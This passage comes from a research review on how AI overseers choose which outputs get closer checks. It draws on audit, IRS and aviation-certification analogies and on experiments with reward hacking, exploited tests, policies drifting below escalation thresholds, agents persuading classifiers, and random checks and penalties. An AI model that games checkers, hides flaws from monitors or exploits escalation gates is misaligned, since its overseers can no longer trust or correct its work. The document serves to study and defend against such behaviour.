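In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) apply the selection argument to AI agents that do safety research. They argue that training for human approval will concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents aren't sabotaging the research. Reviewers may also have to rush because agents can produce so much work, and they may not recognise mistakes that a human researcher would never make.

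This conclusion rests on an argument rather than an experiment. It concerns the mix of mistakes, so agents could make fewer mistakes than people and still leave reviewers with a higher proportion of hidden ones. For many tasks, later work would expose those mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues worry that in safety research this may not happen in time, because developers could release a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment.

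A mistake can be hard to catch without making reviewers check less. Wen and colleagues' participants looked just as hard at the trained model's programs and still missed more flaws. A policy would learn to avoid deep checks only if its flawed answers also lowered the overseer's estimate of how much checking they need.

No published experiment appears to have tracked a judge's effort, or how often a gate escalates flawed answers, while a policy was being trained against that judge. Liu and colleagues fixed each judge's level of reasoning in advance, and Mahmoud and colleagues tracked how often credit was wrongly given but not effort. The claim that training makes flawed answers less likely to receive deep checks is therefore an inference from separate findings about style, confidence and reward. A drop in escalation during training would not be enough to confirm it, because better answers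 also need fewer deep checks. Researchers would have to count escalations separately for flawed and sound answers.

The closest experiment used a real gate during training, and its results were mildly encouraging. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with a fast reward model that compared pairs of answers. When the reward model was uncertain about a pair, the gate sent it to DeepSeek-R1, a slower reasoning model. The gate sent 6.6%, 9.0% and 18.3% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 in three versions of the experiment.

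On Arena-Hard, the resulting policies won 28.9%, 28.9% and 29.8% of comparisons with an older GPT-4 model. Policies trained with about the same amount of random escalation won 26.5%, 27.7% and 28.5%. These differences are small compared with the margins of error of about 2 points either way. Some of the gap is probably noise, because the policy trained with the least random escalation did worse than one trained with no escalation (28.1%). The experiment was short, with one pass through about 19,500 prompts. The reported results cover only the total number of escalations and the quality of the final policies, and a policy could have started to avoid deep checks without changing either much.

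This gate's design may also have protected it. The gate measured how far a pair of answers was from the reward model's training data. It ignored uncertainty that comes from people disagreeing about which answer is better, because a stronger judge can't resolve that. A policy that began producing an unfamiliar kind of answer would therefore tend to trigger more deep checks, but flawed answers that resemble familiar good ones would still get through.

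## How auditors, tax agencies and aviation regulators choose what to examine closely

Company managers, taxpayers and aircraft manufacturers can also learn which parts of their work get little scrutiny. Auditors, tax agencies and aviation regulators can't examine everything, so they use an early estimate of risk to decide where to look closely, much as an AI overseer uses a gate. Some of these systems are decades old, and researchers and official reviews have documented several ways the estimates go wrong.

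### The audit risk model

An auditor checks whether a company's accounts contain a material misstatement, which is an error or fraud large enough to affect investors' decisions. Auditors plan this work with the audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Auditors treat audit risk, the chance that they approve accounts containing a material misstatement, as the product of three factors. Inherent risk is the chance that a misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own safeguards fail to prevent or correct it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. The auditor can only estimate inherent and control risk, but can lower detection risk by testing more.

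Suppose an auditor accepts an audit risk of 5% for each of two accounts.

| Account | Inherent risk | Control risk | Chance of a misstatement before testing | Highest acceptable detection risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsold stock | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12.5% |
| Rent | 20% | 50% | 10% | 50% |

The tests on stock must catch seven out of eight misstatements, while the tests on rent need to catch only half. Auditors usually use ratings such as "high" and "low" instead of percentages, but the reasoning is the same. Under this model, auditors set a limit on risk and vary the amount of testing to stay within it, unlike a gate with a fixed number of deep checks.

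Auditing standards require this link. *AS 1101*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, requires a lower detection risk where the assessed risk is higher, and therefore more evidence from testing. The auditor assesses the risk and must base that assessment on evidence. Under an earlier version, *Auditing Standard No. 8*, an auditor who planned to rely on a company's safeguards had to test them first.

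The company can still influence the assessment, because its managers keep the records and run the safeguards. Managers who commit fraud can also choose where to do it. If they bypass the safeguards, a false figure has a 12.5% chance of escaping the tests on stock and a 50% chance of escaping the tests on rent. The 10% estimate for rent may have been right for accidental errors, but the light testing it leads to makes fraud easier to hide in rent than in stock. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warns auditors about assessments that focus on error and overlook fraud.

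### Noticing fraud risk and testing for it

An auditor who notices a risk of fraud still has to choose tests that would expose it. In *How Do Audit Seniors Respond to Heightened Fraud Risk*, Hammersley, Johnstone and Kadous (2011) asked audit seniors, experienced staff below the rank of manager, to adapt a standard set of tests for a client with a heightened risk of fraud. The clues pointed to a specific kind of fraud. The researchers varied what they told the seniors about a serious weakness in the client's safeguards.

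*How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (Emory Business, 2012) reports that audit seniors who received more information about a weakness wrote lower-quality, inefficient audit plans. Hammersley and colleagues found that plans were better when seniors had identified more risk factors specific to the fraud. An auditor who knows only that the risk is high may add tests that would never reveal the fraud.

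Simon (2008), in *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations on Auditors' Identification*, found a similar link. Auditors who identified more of the relevant fraud risks could name more tests aimed at fraud. Those with a lower share of relevant tests were more likely to consult a forensic specialist. A good system for deciding when to look more closely would also direct more help to weaker plans.

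These results suggest that when a gate flags an item for closer checking, it should also pass on the reason. Yang and colleagues found something similar with coding agents, where one sentence about the limits of a task helped the checkers far more than a stronger model did.

Auditors may also find fraud risk hardest to estimate when the estimate matters most. In laboratory experiments by Bloomfield, people playing auditors had more trouble assessing the risk when their best strategy depended heavily on the assessment. They had particular trouble when strong safeguards were combined with high legal liability. This is plausible because strong safeguards favor little testing and high liability favors a lot, so a small change in the estimate can reverse the decision.

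### Bowlin's experiment on low-risk accounts

Bowlin (2011), in *Risk-Based Auditing, Strategic Prompts, and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk*, tested whether auditors expect managers to exploit audit plans. In a simplified audit game, participants playing auditors divided limited resources among several accounts, which differed in their risk of unintentional misstatement. Other participants played managers, who could override an account, meaning deliberately misstate it.

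The auditors concentrated on the accounts with a high risk of ordinary misstatement and neglected the others. The managers took advantage of this and overrode the low-risk accounts more often than the high-risk ones. Bowlin also asked some auditors to predict what managers expected them to do and how managers would respond. This led them to put more resources into the low-risk accounts, whether they had many resources or few.

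In *Can strategic reasoning prompts improve auditors' sensitivity to fraud risk*, a dissertation on the same question, prompted auditors used more resources in total than unprompted auditors and devoted almost all of the increase to low-risk accounts. The unprompted auditors therefore had resources left when they stopped. An overseer that always uses its full budget might gain less from such a prompt, because it would have to take the extra effort from other checks.

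An invented example shows the drawback of moving effort from one account to another. An auditor has ten hours for two accounts, and each hour spent on one adds 10 percentage points to the chance of finding a misstatement there. Ordinary errors occur in 40% of high-risk accounts and 10% of low-risk ones.

| Hours on the high-risk and low-risk accounts | Ordinary errors found per 100 audits | Chance of finding a fraud in the account that suits the manager best |
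|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 34 | 20% |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 50% |

An even split more than doubles the chance of finding the fraud but finds nine fewer ordinary errors in every 100 audits. The better plan depends on how common and how damaging fraud is. An auditor who has found few frauds in low-risk accounts may have found so few because they rarely looked there.

A follow-up experiment, *Contrast Effects and Auditor Sensitivity to the Strategic Risk of Fraud*, offers a reason for the neglect. Auditors who assess several accounts together use differences in ordinary error risk as a shortcut for dividing their effort among them. A gate that ranks a batch of answers by apparent difficulty works in much the same way.

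Managers also respond to what they believe about auditors. Culverhouse College of Business' *Auditors can prevent fraud just by tipping their hand* describes a later study in which managers thought they were more likely to be caught, and were less likely to commit fraud, after learning that auditors consider how managers might manipulate the accounts.

All of this evidence about strategy comes from simplified games, so it can't show how much real fraud is in low-risk accounts. Real audits don't show this either, because missed frauds are usually discovered when an insider reports them, a company runs out of money or someone re-examines old accounts, and nobody can count the frauds that are never discovered.

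For AI judges, the most useful lesson from the comparison is that a risk estimate based on accidental errors stops being accurate once the examined party benefits from how the overseer uses it. The managers in Bowlin's game had to work out where auditors would look, but a policy in training can drift towards flaws the judge neglects without predicting where the judge will look.

A policy also gets feedback much more often than a company, whose accounts usually get one full audit a year. The policy in Lyu and colleagues' experiment received 256 verdicts at every training step. A manager who commits fraud risks prison, but a policy loses only the reward for one answer, so a warning about closer scrutiny may not deter it. But developers, unlike auditors, can test the same policy repeatedly and retrain it.

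### How the IRS scores tax returns

Since the 1970s, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used statistical models to help choose tax returns for audit, as Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) explain in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*. The basic method has historically been a form of linear discriminant analysis, which multiplies the figures on a return by fixed weights and adds the results to get a score that separates likely misreporters from other taxpayers. Simple rules and tips from informants also lead to audits.

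Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that, in some programmes, after the IRS scores returns, an examiner reads the selected ones and picks the most promising issues to investigate. In the main programme for low-income workers' tax credits, selection is fully automatic. The IRS received about 148 million returns for 2014 and chose 780,627 of them, or 0.53%, for ordinary audits.

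Taxpayers can influence their scores because they fill in the returns. The IRS limits this influence by using outside records, such as employers' wage reports, and by keeping the details of its models secret.

An ordinary audit shows whether the model was right about a return it selected, but gives no information about the returns the model passed over. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A model trained only on audits of the returns it selected could keep missing the same kind of misreporting indefinitely.

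The IRS therefore also audits a random sample of returns, almost line by line. These research audits made up only about 2% of audited returns for 2014, but they supply data on every kind of taxpayer. There were 71,878 of them between 2010 and 2014. The IRS stratifies the sample, drawing separately from different groups of taxpayers, and then weights the results to represent the whole population. Random audits may also deter cheating, but they matter here mainly as training data and as a test of the scores.

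The example of the thousand answers shows why the sample has to be random. A bad gate's 200 deep checks included only five flawed answers, so an estimate based on them would put the overall rate at 2.5%. A random 200 would include about 20, which gives the correct rate of 10%. Black and colleagues note, however, that even random audits understate tax evasion by people with high incomes, so a model that learns from them may underestimate it too.

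### Any error or dollars owed

Before the IRS trains a model, it has to decide what the model should predict. Black and colleagues used data from the random audits to compare a model that predicted whether a taxpayer had understated the tax they owed by more than $200 with one that predicted the amount understated.

Predicting the dollar amount of misreporting moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes and recovered significantly more tax. Both the rate of misreporting and the average amount were highest in the top tenth of incomes, yet the actual audit rate from 2011 to 2014 was highest for people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000. More flexible models that predicted whether a return had any error were more accurate, but they moved audits further from high incomes towards middle ones. More accurate predictions can therefore make the choice of audits worse if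 the model predicts the wrong quantity.

The cost of an audit can change the order again. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of a $600 error and another has a 40% chance of a $20,000 error. The first is more likely to contain an error, but the second has a much larger expected error ($8,000 compared with $540). If auditing the first by post costs $23 and auditing the second costs $370, the first audit is expected to find slightly more per dollar spent (about $23 compared with $22).

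When Black and colleagues chose tax audits purely by return on cost, nearly all of them fell on people with lower incomes. A gate that ranks items by benefit per token can likewise leave a whole class of items almost unchecked because checking them takes many tokens. A policy that learned to produce long, complicated answers might then avoid scrutiny, much as the owner of a business with complicated accounts might avoid an audit.

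### Tax credits and racial disparity

Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not record race. They used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to infer the probability that the person was Black. Two estimates with opposite biases gave the lower and upper limits of the range.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends on their earnings and children. By the lower estimate, the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Its main programme for auditing claimants aimed to find people who had claimed too much in credits, and gave less priority to finding people who had underpaid by hiding income.

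Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to simulate four ways of choosing the same number of claimants. Two used a model's predictions, and two used the true amounts, which the IRS could not know in advance.

| Basis for choosing returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Audited returns with underreported tax | Average underreported tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted excess credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | 89% | $5,952 |
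| Predicted total underreported tax | 0.45% | 1.71% | 90% | $10,164 |
| Actual excess credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | 100% | $9,595 |
| Actual total underreported tax | 0.74% | 1.63% | 100% | $22,578 |

Changing the target from excess credits to total tax reversed the disparity. The largest amounts came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared to qualify for the credit, and those people were disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about which children a taxpayer could claim were more common on Black taxpayers' returns, partly because the rules handle differences between families badly. Unlike hidden income, which has no upper limit, these mistakes can't be worth more than the credits themselves.

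This contrast is between two kinds of underpayment, whereas Black and colleagues contrasted any error with dollars owed. Elzayn and colleagues found no evidence that predicting the amount of excess credits, instead of the chance of an excess, drove the racial disparity.

Some of the disparity probably came from prediction errors. Choosing returns to audit by their excess credits produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points with perfect knowledge and 1.75 with a model's predictions, possibly because birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack information about the father, which makes it harder to confirm a claim.

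The IRS could not have detected the problem from the share of its audits that found underreported tax. That share was about nine in ten with either prediction, but the average amount underreported was 71% higher when the model predicted total tax. Similarly, a gate can look successful because most of the answers it escalates contain some flaw, even if it escalates minor mistakes and lets serious ones through.

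Changing the target would also raise the share of audited claimants with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the cost would rise nearly tenfold if the number of audits stayed the same. Elzayn and colleagues found that the additional tax would exceed the additional cost, but the IRS would probably have to do fewer audits at first because business income takes more time and expertise to check.

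AI overseers share the selective labels problem, since an answer that gets only a quick check has no second verdict to learn from. They also have to choose which errors to prioritize, because a gate trained to find wrong verdicts of any kind would give a wrong verdict about a trivial slip the same weight as one about a deleted database.

Taxpayers adapt more slowly than a policy in training. They usually file once a year, rarely learn why the IRS did or didn't choose them, and can face penalties if an audit finds a problem. Random audits from several years can therefore be usefully combined. A policy can change within one training run, so its overseer would need new random checks throughout the run. These should be easier to arrange than tax audits, because a deep check of an answer doesn't delay anyone's refund or require months of paperwork.

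### The hazard rating of MCAS

In aviation, the company under examination makes the first estimate of risk. An aircraft manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail and rates the effects of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its delegates then review the analysis. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, explains in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the rating determines the safety requirements for the equipment and for pilots' procedures and training.

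The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. MCAS activated when one of the plane's two sensors showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, even if the other did not. If the pilots countered the movement with the trim switches and that sensor's reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again after five seconds.

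False sensor readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", which means it should be rare and might reduce control or increase the pilots' workload. The rating assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. Boeing tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate a sensor failure that could cause this movement, so the test left out the failure's other effects. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook and alerts warned that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

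The assumed reaction time was also optimistic. The FAA's guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by an international team of regulators and other experts, explains that at 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move only a little over 1 degree in those four seconds, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. The team found no studies that supported these times and cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

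Boeing also concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would fully correct each of them. On the Lion Air flight, the stabiliser moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements.

### How the rating affected the review

The "major" rating meant that Boeing faced less strict requirements than it would have for a hazardous or catastrophic failure. A hazardous failure must have a probability of no more than one in ten million, while a minor one needs no numerical analysis. Boeing rated the loss of MCAS, as opposed to its unintended activation, as minor.

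Boeing did rate one MCAS failure as hazardous, but its calculation included a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions. This allowed the failure itself to have a probability of one in 10,000 and still meet the target. The review team considered this a non-standard use of the guidance. As in the audit risk model, a low estimate for an earlier factor makes the later requirement easier to meet.

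Boeing first intended MCAS for high speeds and later extended it to low speeds. According to the NTSB, Boeing then had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator, and the rating stayed the same. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the written safety assessment covered only an earlier version of the software, without the low-speed settings. Nobody singled out MCAS for extra scrutiny of how pilots would interact with it, so nobody designed tests to examine that.

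The FAA's examination was limited too. It first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, then delegated it to a unit of Boeing employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers. A government inspector reported that the FAA's certification engineers did not review MCAS in detail until after the Lion Air crash (Insurance Journal, 2020). In another report, the inspector found a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS at the FAA, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*.

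The rating was probably only one reason for the shallow review. Boeing's engineers didn't consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. Boeing had also spread the description of MCAS across several documents, and the FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The official reviews clearly link the rating to the safety requirements, but they don't show that the FAA delegated the work because of the rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel believes that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

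Its recommendations would make later scrutiny depend less on the first estimate. Manufacturers should describe any change in what a system does as early as possible, whatever its preliminary rating. The FAA should re-examine every major hazard that relies mainly on crew action, to see whether it could be catastrophic.

An AI overseer faces a similar danger if the policy can influence the estimate of how much checking its work needs. Claude Code's classifier avoids one form of this danger because it doesn't read the agent's explanations. The simulator tests also suggest that a gate may do well in evaluations with isolated, planted flaws and still fail when a flaw comes with many other things that need attention.

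The comparison is weaker on speed and feedback. Certifying an aircraft can take five years, so a manufacturer can't use thousands of quick attempts to learn what regulators overlook. A crash also leads to an investigation, whereas a flawed answer that a judge accepts may never be noticed. Regulators can't certify the same aircraft twice to see what difference a risk rating made, but developers can give a judge the same answer labelled "low risk" and "high risk" and measure whether the label changes how closely the judge checks the answer and what it misses.

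## Ways to test and correct the decision not to look harder

When a gate escalates a sound answer, the deep check shows that the extra effort was unnecessary. But when the quick check accepts a flawed answer and the gate fails to escalate it, nobody finds out, just as the IRS learns nothing from tax returns it never audits.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a monitor cannot detect from the training record alone whether the judge has accepted wrong answers. The proof compares two cases with the same judge, policy and problems. Every accepted answer is correct in one case, and some are wrong in the other. The rewards depend only on the judge's verdicts, so training runs the same way in both, and a monitor that reads the whole training record will raise an alarm equally often. The paper also proves that no correction based on the record alone can guarantee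 fewer wrong accepted answers without losing correct ones.

These are worst-case results. A monitor can beat chance if its developers know something about which answers tend to be wrong, but that knowledge has to come from outside the record and can go out of date as the policy changes.

Their experiment shows how misleading a record can be. A small Qwen model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers looked up whether a random quarter of the accepted answers were correct and used the results to correct the training, the model answered correctly 95.2% of the time. Exploiting the flaw was unusually easy to learn because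 the model had imitated examples of it before the main training.

### Random deep checks of accepted answers

The simplest remedy is to deep-check some accepted answers at random, much as the IRS audits a random sample of tax returns.

In the worst case for the thousand answers, the policy has adapted to the gate. The 200 deep checks include only five flawed answers, and the quick check catches 38 of the other 95. The overseer accepts the remaining 57. If it also accepts all 705 sound answers that got only a quick check, it has accepted 762 easy-looking answers, of which about 7.5% are flawed. A deep check that catches 90% of flaws will find one in 6.7% of these answers, so the chance that 50 random deep checks find at least one is

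1 − (1 − 0.067)⁵⁰ ≈ 97%

The 90% may be too high for these answers, since the quick check has already missed their flaws. Suppose the deep check catches 90% of all flaws, including every flaw the quick check catches. It then catches 83% of the flaws the quick check misses, and the chance of finding at least one falls only to 96%.

Estimating how many flaws remain takes more checks. The 50 checks would typically find three or four flawed answers. If they found three, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 140 flawed answers among the 762. Developers can narrow the interval by combining several batches, as long as the policy hasn't changed much between them.

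Rare flaws take many random checks to find. If a deep check would find a flaw in only one accepted answer in 1,000, developers need about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If the rate is one in 100,000, they need about 300,000. To test for rare but disastrous flaws, developers have to plant known examples, as Anthropic did with its testers. Planted examples cover only the flaws that developers think of, although estimates of exposure can suggest which ones to plant.

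If the budget is fixed, each random check replaces one the gate would have chosen. Suppose the overseer moves 50 of its 200 deep checks to a random sample of accepted answers. With the good gate, it would catch about 79 flawed answers instead of 84, if the 50 checks it gives up are typical of the gate's choices. With the bad gate and the adapted policy, it would catch about 45 instead of 42.5.

A judge that knows which items will be rechecked could also save its effort for those. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) therefore includes a hidden random review of outputs that the AI auditor did not flag, so that the developer can still find errors the auditor missed. The reviewer should not be a model similar to the auditor, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

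### Why the best inspections are partly random

Random checks can also discourage cheating. Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) studied how an authority should audit people who know their own income when audits are expensive. In their models, the best schemes are partly random. The chance of an audit depends on what a person reports, but even a suspicious report doesn't always lead to one. If a guaranteed audit makes cheating clearly unprofitable, the authority can save money by lowering the chance of an audit until cheating is only just unprofitable.

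If auditors never check certain kinds of reports, people who want to cheat will file those kinds. A gate that never sends easy-looking answers for a closer check can be exploited in the same way.

The chance of an audit can be low only if there is a penalty. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with checks on outsourced AI training, gives the condition. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, Λ the loss if caught, and P the chance of being caught. Cheating loses money on average when

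Λ/G > (1 − P)/P

If an inspector checks 10 of 200 items at random and one of the 200 is false, the chance of detection, P, is 5%, and the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain to deter cheating. If ten are false, P is about 41% and a penalty of 1.45 times the gain is enough. If a caught cheater only loses the gain, the penalty Λ is zero and cheating has a positive expected gain unless detection is certain.

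A larger penalty may not reduce cheating if the inspector can also change how often they check. Suppose catching a cheat is worth 10 times the effort of a check. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 10% of people cheat, so in equilibrium the cheating rate stays at 10%, whatever the penalty. A larger penalty only makes the inspector check less often. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* finds this "paradox of penalties" in its model of an AI system and its auditor. Developers can avoid it by fixing the rate of random checks in advance, so that the overseer can't cut back when it finds few flaws.

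### What a penalty means for a model in training

People can weigh a penalty before they act, but a policy in training doesn't need to, because the algorithm pushes it away from a flawed answer only after it has written one and the overseer has caught it. The penalty is the reward assigned to the caught answer, and its effect depends on the rewards for the other answers to the same problem.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, worked out how large it has to be. On their programming tasks, a cheap test gives a program 3.5 if it passes and 0.5 if it fails. Suppose that four of 16 programs for a problem exploit a gap in the cheap test and the other 12 fail. A deep check then catches all four. Training pushes the policy towards answers with above-average rewards, so the push depends on what the caught programs get:

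| Reward for each of the four programs | Group average | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (no deep check) | 1.25 | +2.25 |
| 0.5 (the same as a failure) | 0.5 | 0 |
| −2.5 (a penalty) | −0.25 | −2.25 |

Taking away the undeserved reward only stops the push towards the exploit. Reversing it takes a reward below that of an honest failure.

Li and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model whose programs already exploited the quick test 24% of the time. The deep check ran the full set of tests on up to a third of the accepted programs. With the −2.5 penalty and random selection, 36% to 56% of programs still used the exploit at the end, compared with 53% without deep checks. Selecting programs from the problems with the fewest accepted programs brought the share close to zero with about half as many deep checks. An accepted exploit has the largest advantage on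 these problems, which is also why Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard ones.

Targeting did not work without the penalty. Checking the eight groups with the fewest accepted programs at each step left 46% of programs using the exploit when caught programs got the same reward as failures, compared with 0.04% when they were penalized. Targeting also failed in both runs that checked a tenth of accepted programs, but succeeded in both that checked a fifth.

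Random checks can work if the correction is stronger. On arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues increased the penalty in proportion to how rarely checks happened, and exploits fell below 1%. Their models solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new problems than those trained with targeted checks, probably because rare, large penalties make training noisy. Moya and colleagues also made random checks work, using a correction designed to preserve the growth in accepted answers.

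Frequent mild penalties may work better than rare severe ones. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots on rewards from a weak reward model. For some answers, they replaced this reward with a score from stronger models and subtracted a penalty if the weak model's reward had been much too high. A standard economic model predicts that a 2% chance of a large penalty deters as well as a 20% chance of a penalty one tenth the size. In the experiment, the 20% chance raised the chatbots' win rate by about 4 points more than the 2% chance did, and rare severe penalties barely beat no checks. Part of the difference may come from the replacement scores, since more frequent checks also replace more of the weak model's rewards with better ones.

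Wang and colleagues also tried a targeted rule that checked an answer whenever the weak model scored it much higher than a second weak model did. Per check, this rule worked no better than choosing answers at random. They also found slightly more training answers than expected just below the threshold for a check. The effect was small, and they call it only a first sign of evasion, but it is the most direct evidence so far that a policy can learn to avoid deep checks. A policy can't avoid random checks this way because they have no threshold.

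The two studies reached different conclusions about targeting, probably because they chose what to check differently. Li and colleagues checked where an undeserved reward would have the most influence on training, while Wang and colleagues checked where two weak models disagreed. A reasonable plan is to use targeted checks to correct the policy and a smaller random sample to test whether the targeting still works. Both studies relied on deep checks that were much better than the quick ones. Li and colleagues warn that if the deep check has blind spots, penalties will push the policy towards them.

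A penalty has no effect on a model that no longer learns. Developers can still check its work at random to measure the gate's errors and fix them, and they can use the examples they catch when they next train the model.

### Hiding the agent's account of its work

A policy can also influence a checker through what it writes about its own work. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic removes the agent's messages before the classifier sees the session, so the agent can't get an action approved by claiming, for example, that the user had already agreed to it. Anthropic also removes command output, because files and web pages can contain an attacker's instructions.

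In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions when it also saw the agent's messages and the command output. When it saw only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic suggests that a shorter record is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less influence. Anthropic added the messages and output together, and its article gives no figures for that test, so it is unclear how much of the decline came from the agent's explanations.

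The remedy targets a policy that learns to write persuasive excuses, but it can also help with honest mistakes, since plausible explanations mislead judges even when nobody has trained a model to persuade. The main drawback is missing information. If the user never mentioned a job number, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. Yang and colleagues showed how much such gaps can matter in their tests with cancelled jobs. The overseer can recover some of the missing information by looking up the facts itself, as Claude Code does before commands that might erase unsaved work. A separate monitor can also read the agent's reasoning for signs of bad intent.

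For a proof or an essay, the explanation is often the work itself. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured what checkers lose without the explanation by asking 19 students and three inexpensive language models to judge answers to 40 mathematics problems.

| Checker | Correct verdicts from the answer alone | Correct verdicts with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
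| Students | 84% | 81% |
| Language models without reasoning | 55% | 85% |
| Language models with reasoning | 85% | 91% |

Hiding the explanation did not hurt the students' performance, because they could solve the problems themselves. The models without reasoning were close to guessing when they saw only the answer. This is a problem for a gate because a quick check usually has no reasoning, so it depends most on the explanation, which might be misleading.

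### Training the checker to spend its effort well

Developers can also train a checker to give more accurate probabilities and to reason only when it is unsure. In *StartLux-Decision*, Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026) built such checkers with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Like JEV, they return a probability for each permitted answer. If the highest probability is at least 0.9, the checker answers immediately. Otherwise, it writes up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning, produces new probabilities and averages them with the old ones, giving the new ones three times the weight.

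The reward for the reasoning is

score after reasoning − score before reasoning − 0.0001 × (tokens beyond 3,072)

The score is a proper scoring rule, which means a checker gets the best average score by stating its true probabilities. The simplest example is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A checker that is right 70% of the time has an average squared error of 0.21 if it states 70%, but 0.29 if it states 99%. Rewarding only correct answers would not penalise this overconfidence.

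Of 7,800 computer-generated decisions, many of which needed some calculation, the largest checker judged 39% immediately and got 96% of those right. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%, correcting 1,783 errors and introducing 94. But the immediate answers, which the checker never re-examined, included about 120 errors, roughly a quarter of all those that remained.

The training could not fix these errors either, because a fixed threshold decides when the checker reasons and the reward applied only to questions on which its initial confidence was below 0.9. These errors can limit how many answers a user can safely accept. To keep the error rate under 5% with the smallest checker, a user could accept only 2% of its answers, but could accept 23% by considering only those it had reasoned about.

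Training with calibration in the reward had little effect on calibration. The smallest checker's confidence after reasoning was off by 9.0 percentage points before this training and 8.1 after it, but simple rescaling brought both figures to about 3. The training mainly reduced computation. The middle-sized checker's reasoning became 65% shorter, and the share that finished within the token limit rose from 46% to 94%.

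Penalizing length can also make a checker less accurate. Zhuang and colleagues trained their smallest checker with a penalty that started at 512 tokens instead of 3,072. They tested it on pairs of nearly identical questions and counted a pair only if the checker got both right. Its score fell from 60% of pairs before the training to 53% after. A checker trained to save effort can therefore stop too early on questions that need long calculations.

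This approach handles honest misjudgment better than it handles a policy that adapts to the checker. When the middle-sized checker was 80% to 90% confident in an answer, the answer was correct 92% of the time. When the researchers generated 32 answers to each problem and kept only the one with the highest confidence, accuracy in the same confidence range fell to 78%. Picking the top score favours answers that the checker overrates, and training against a checker probably does the same. Zhuang and colleagues recalibrated the confidence on answers already selected this way, which kept the gap between confidence and accuracy within 2.7 points in 184 tests. On unfamiliar datasets, the checkers were still overconfident by up to 6.1 points. Developers should therefore fit thresholds to answers that the current system accepts on the task at hand, and they can use random deep checks to label those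 answers.

Developers can also watch for unusually low effort. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, a paper from OpenAI, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) note that such low effort is observable and can trigger an alert.

### Answers that are easier to check

Developers can train the policy to write answers in which any flaws are easier to find, instead of improving the checker. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics. They first trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then rewarded a much larger model, the prover, for solutions that the verifier scored highly. These had to be correct when the prover was in its "helpful" role and incorrect when it was in its "sneaky" role. They repeated the process, each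 time training a new verifier on examples that included the prover's latest solutions.

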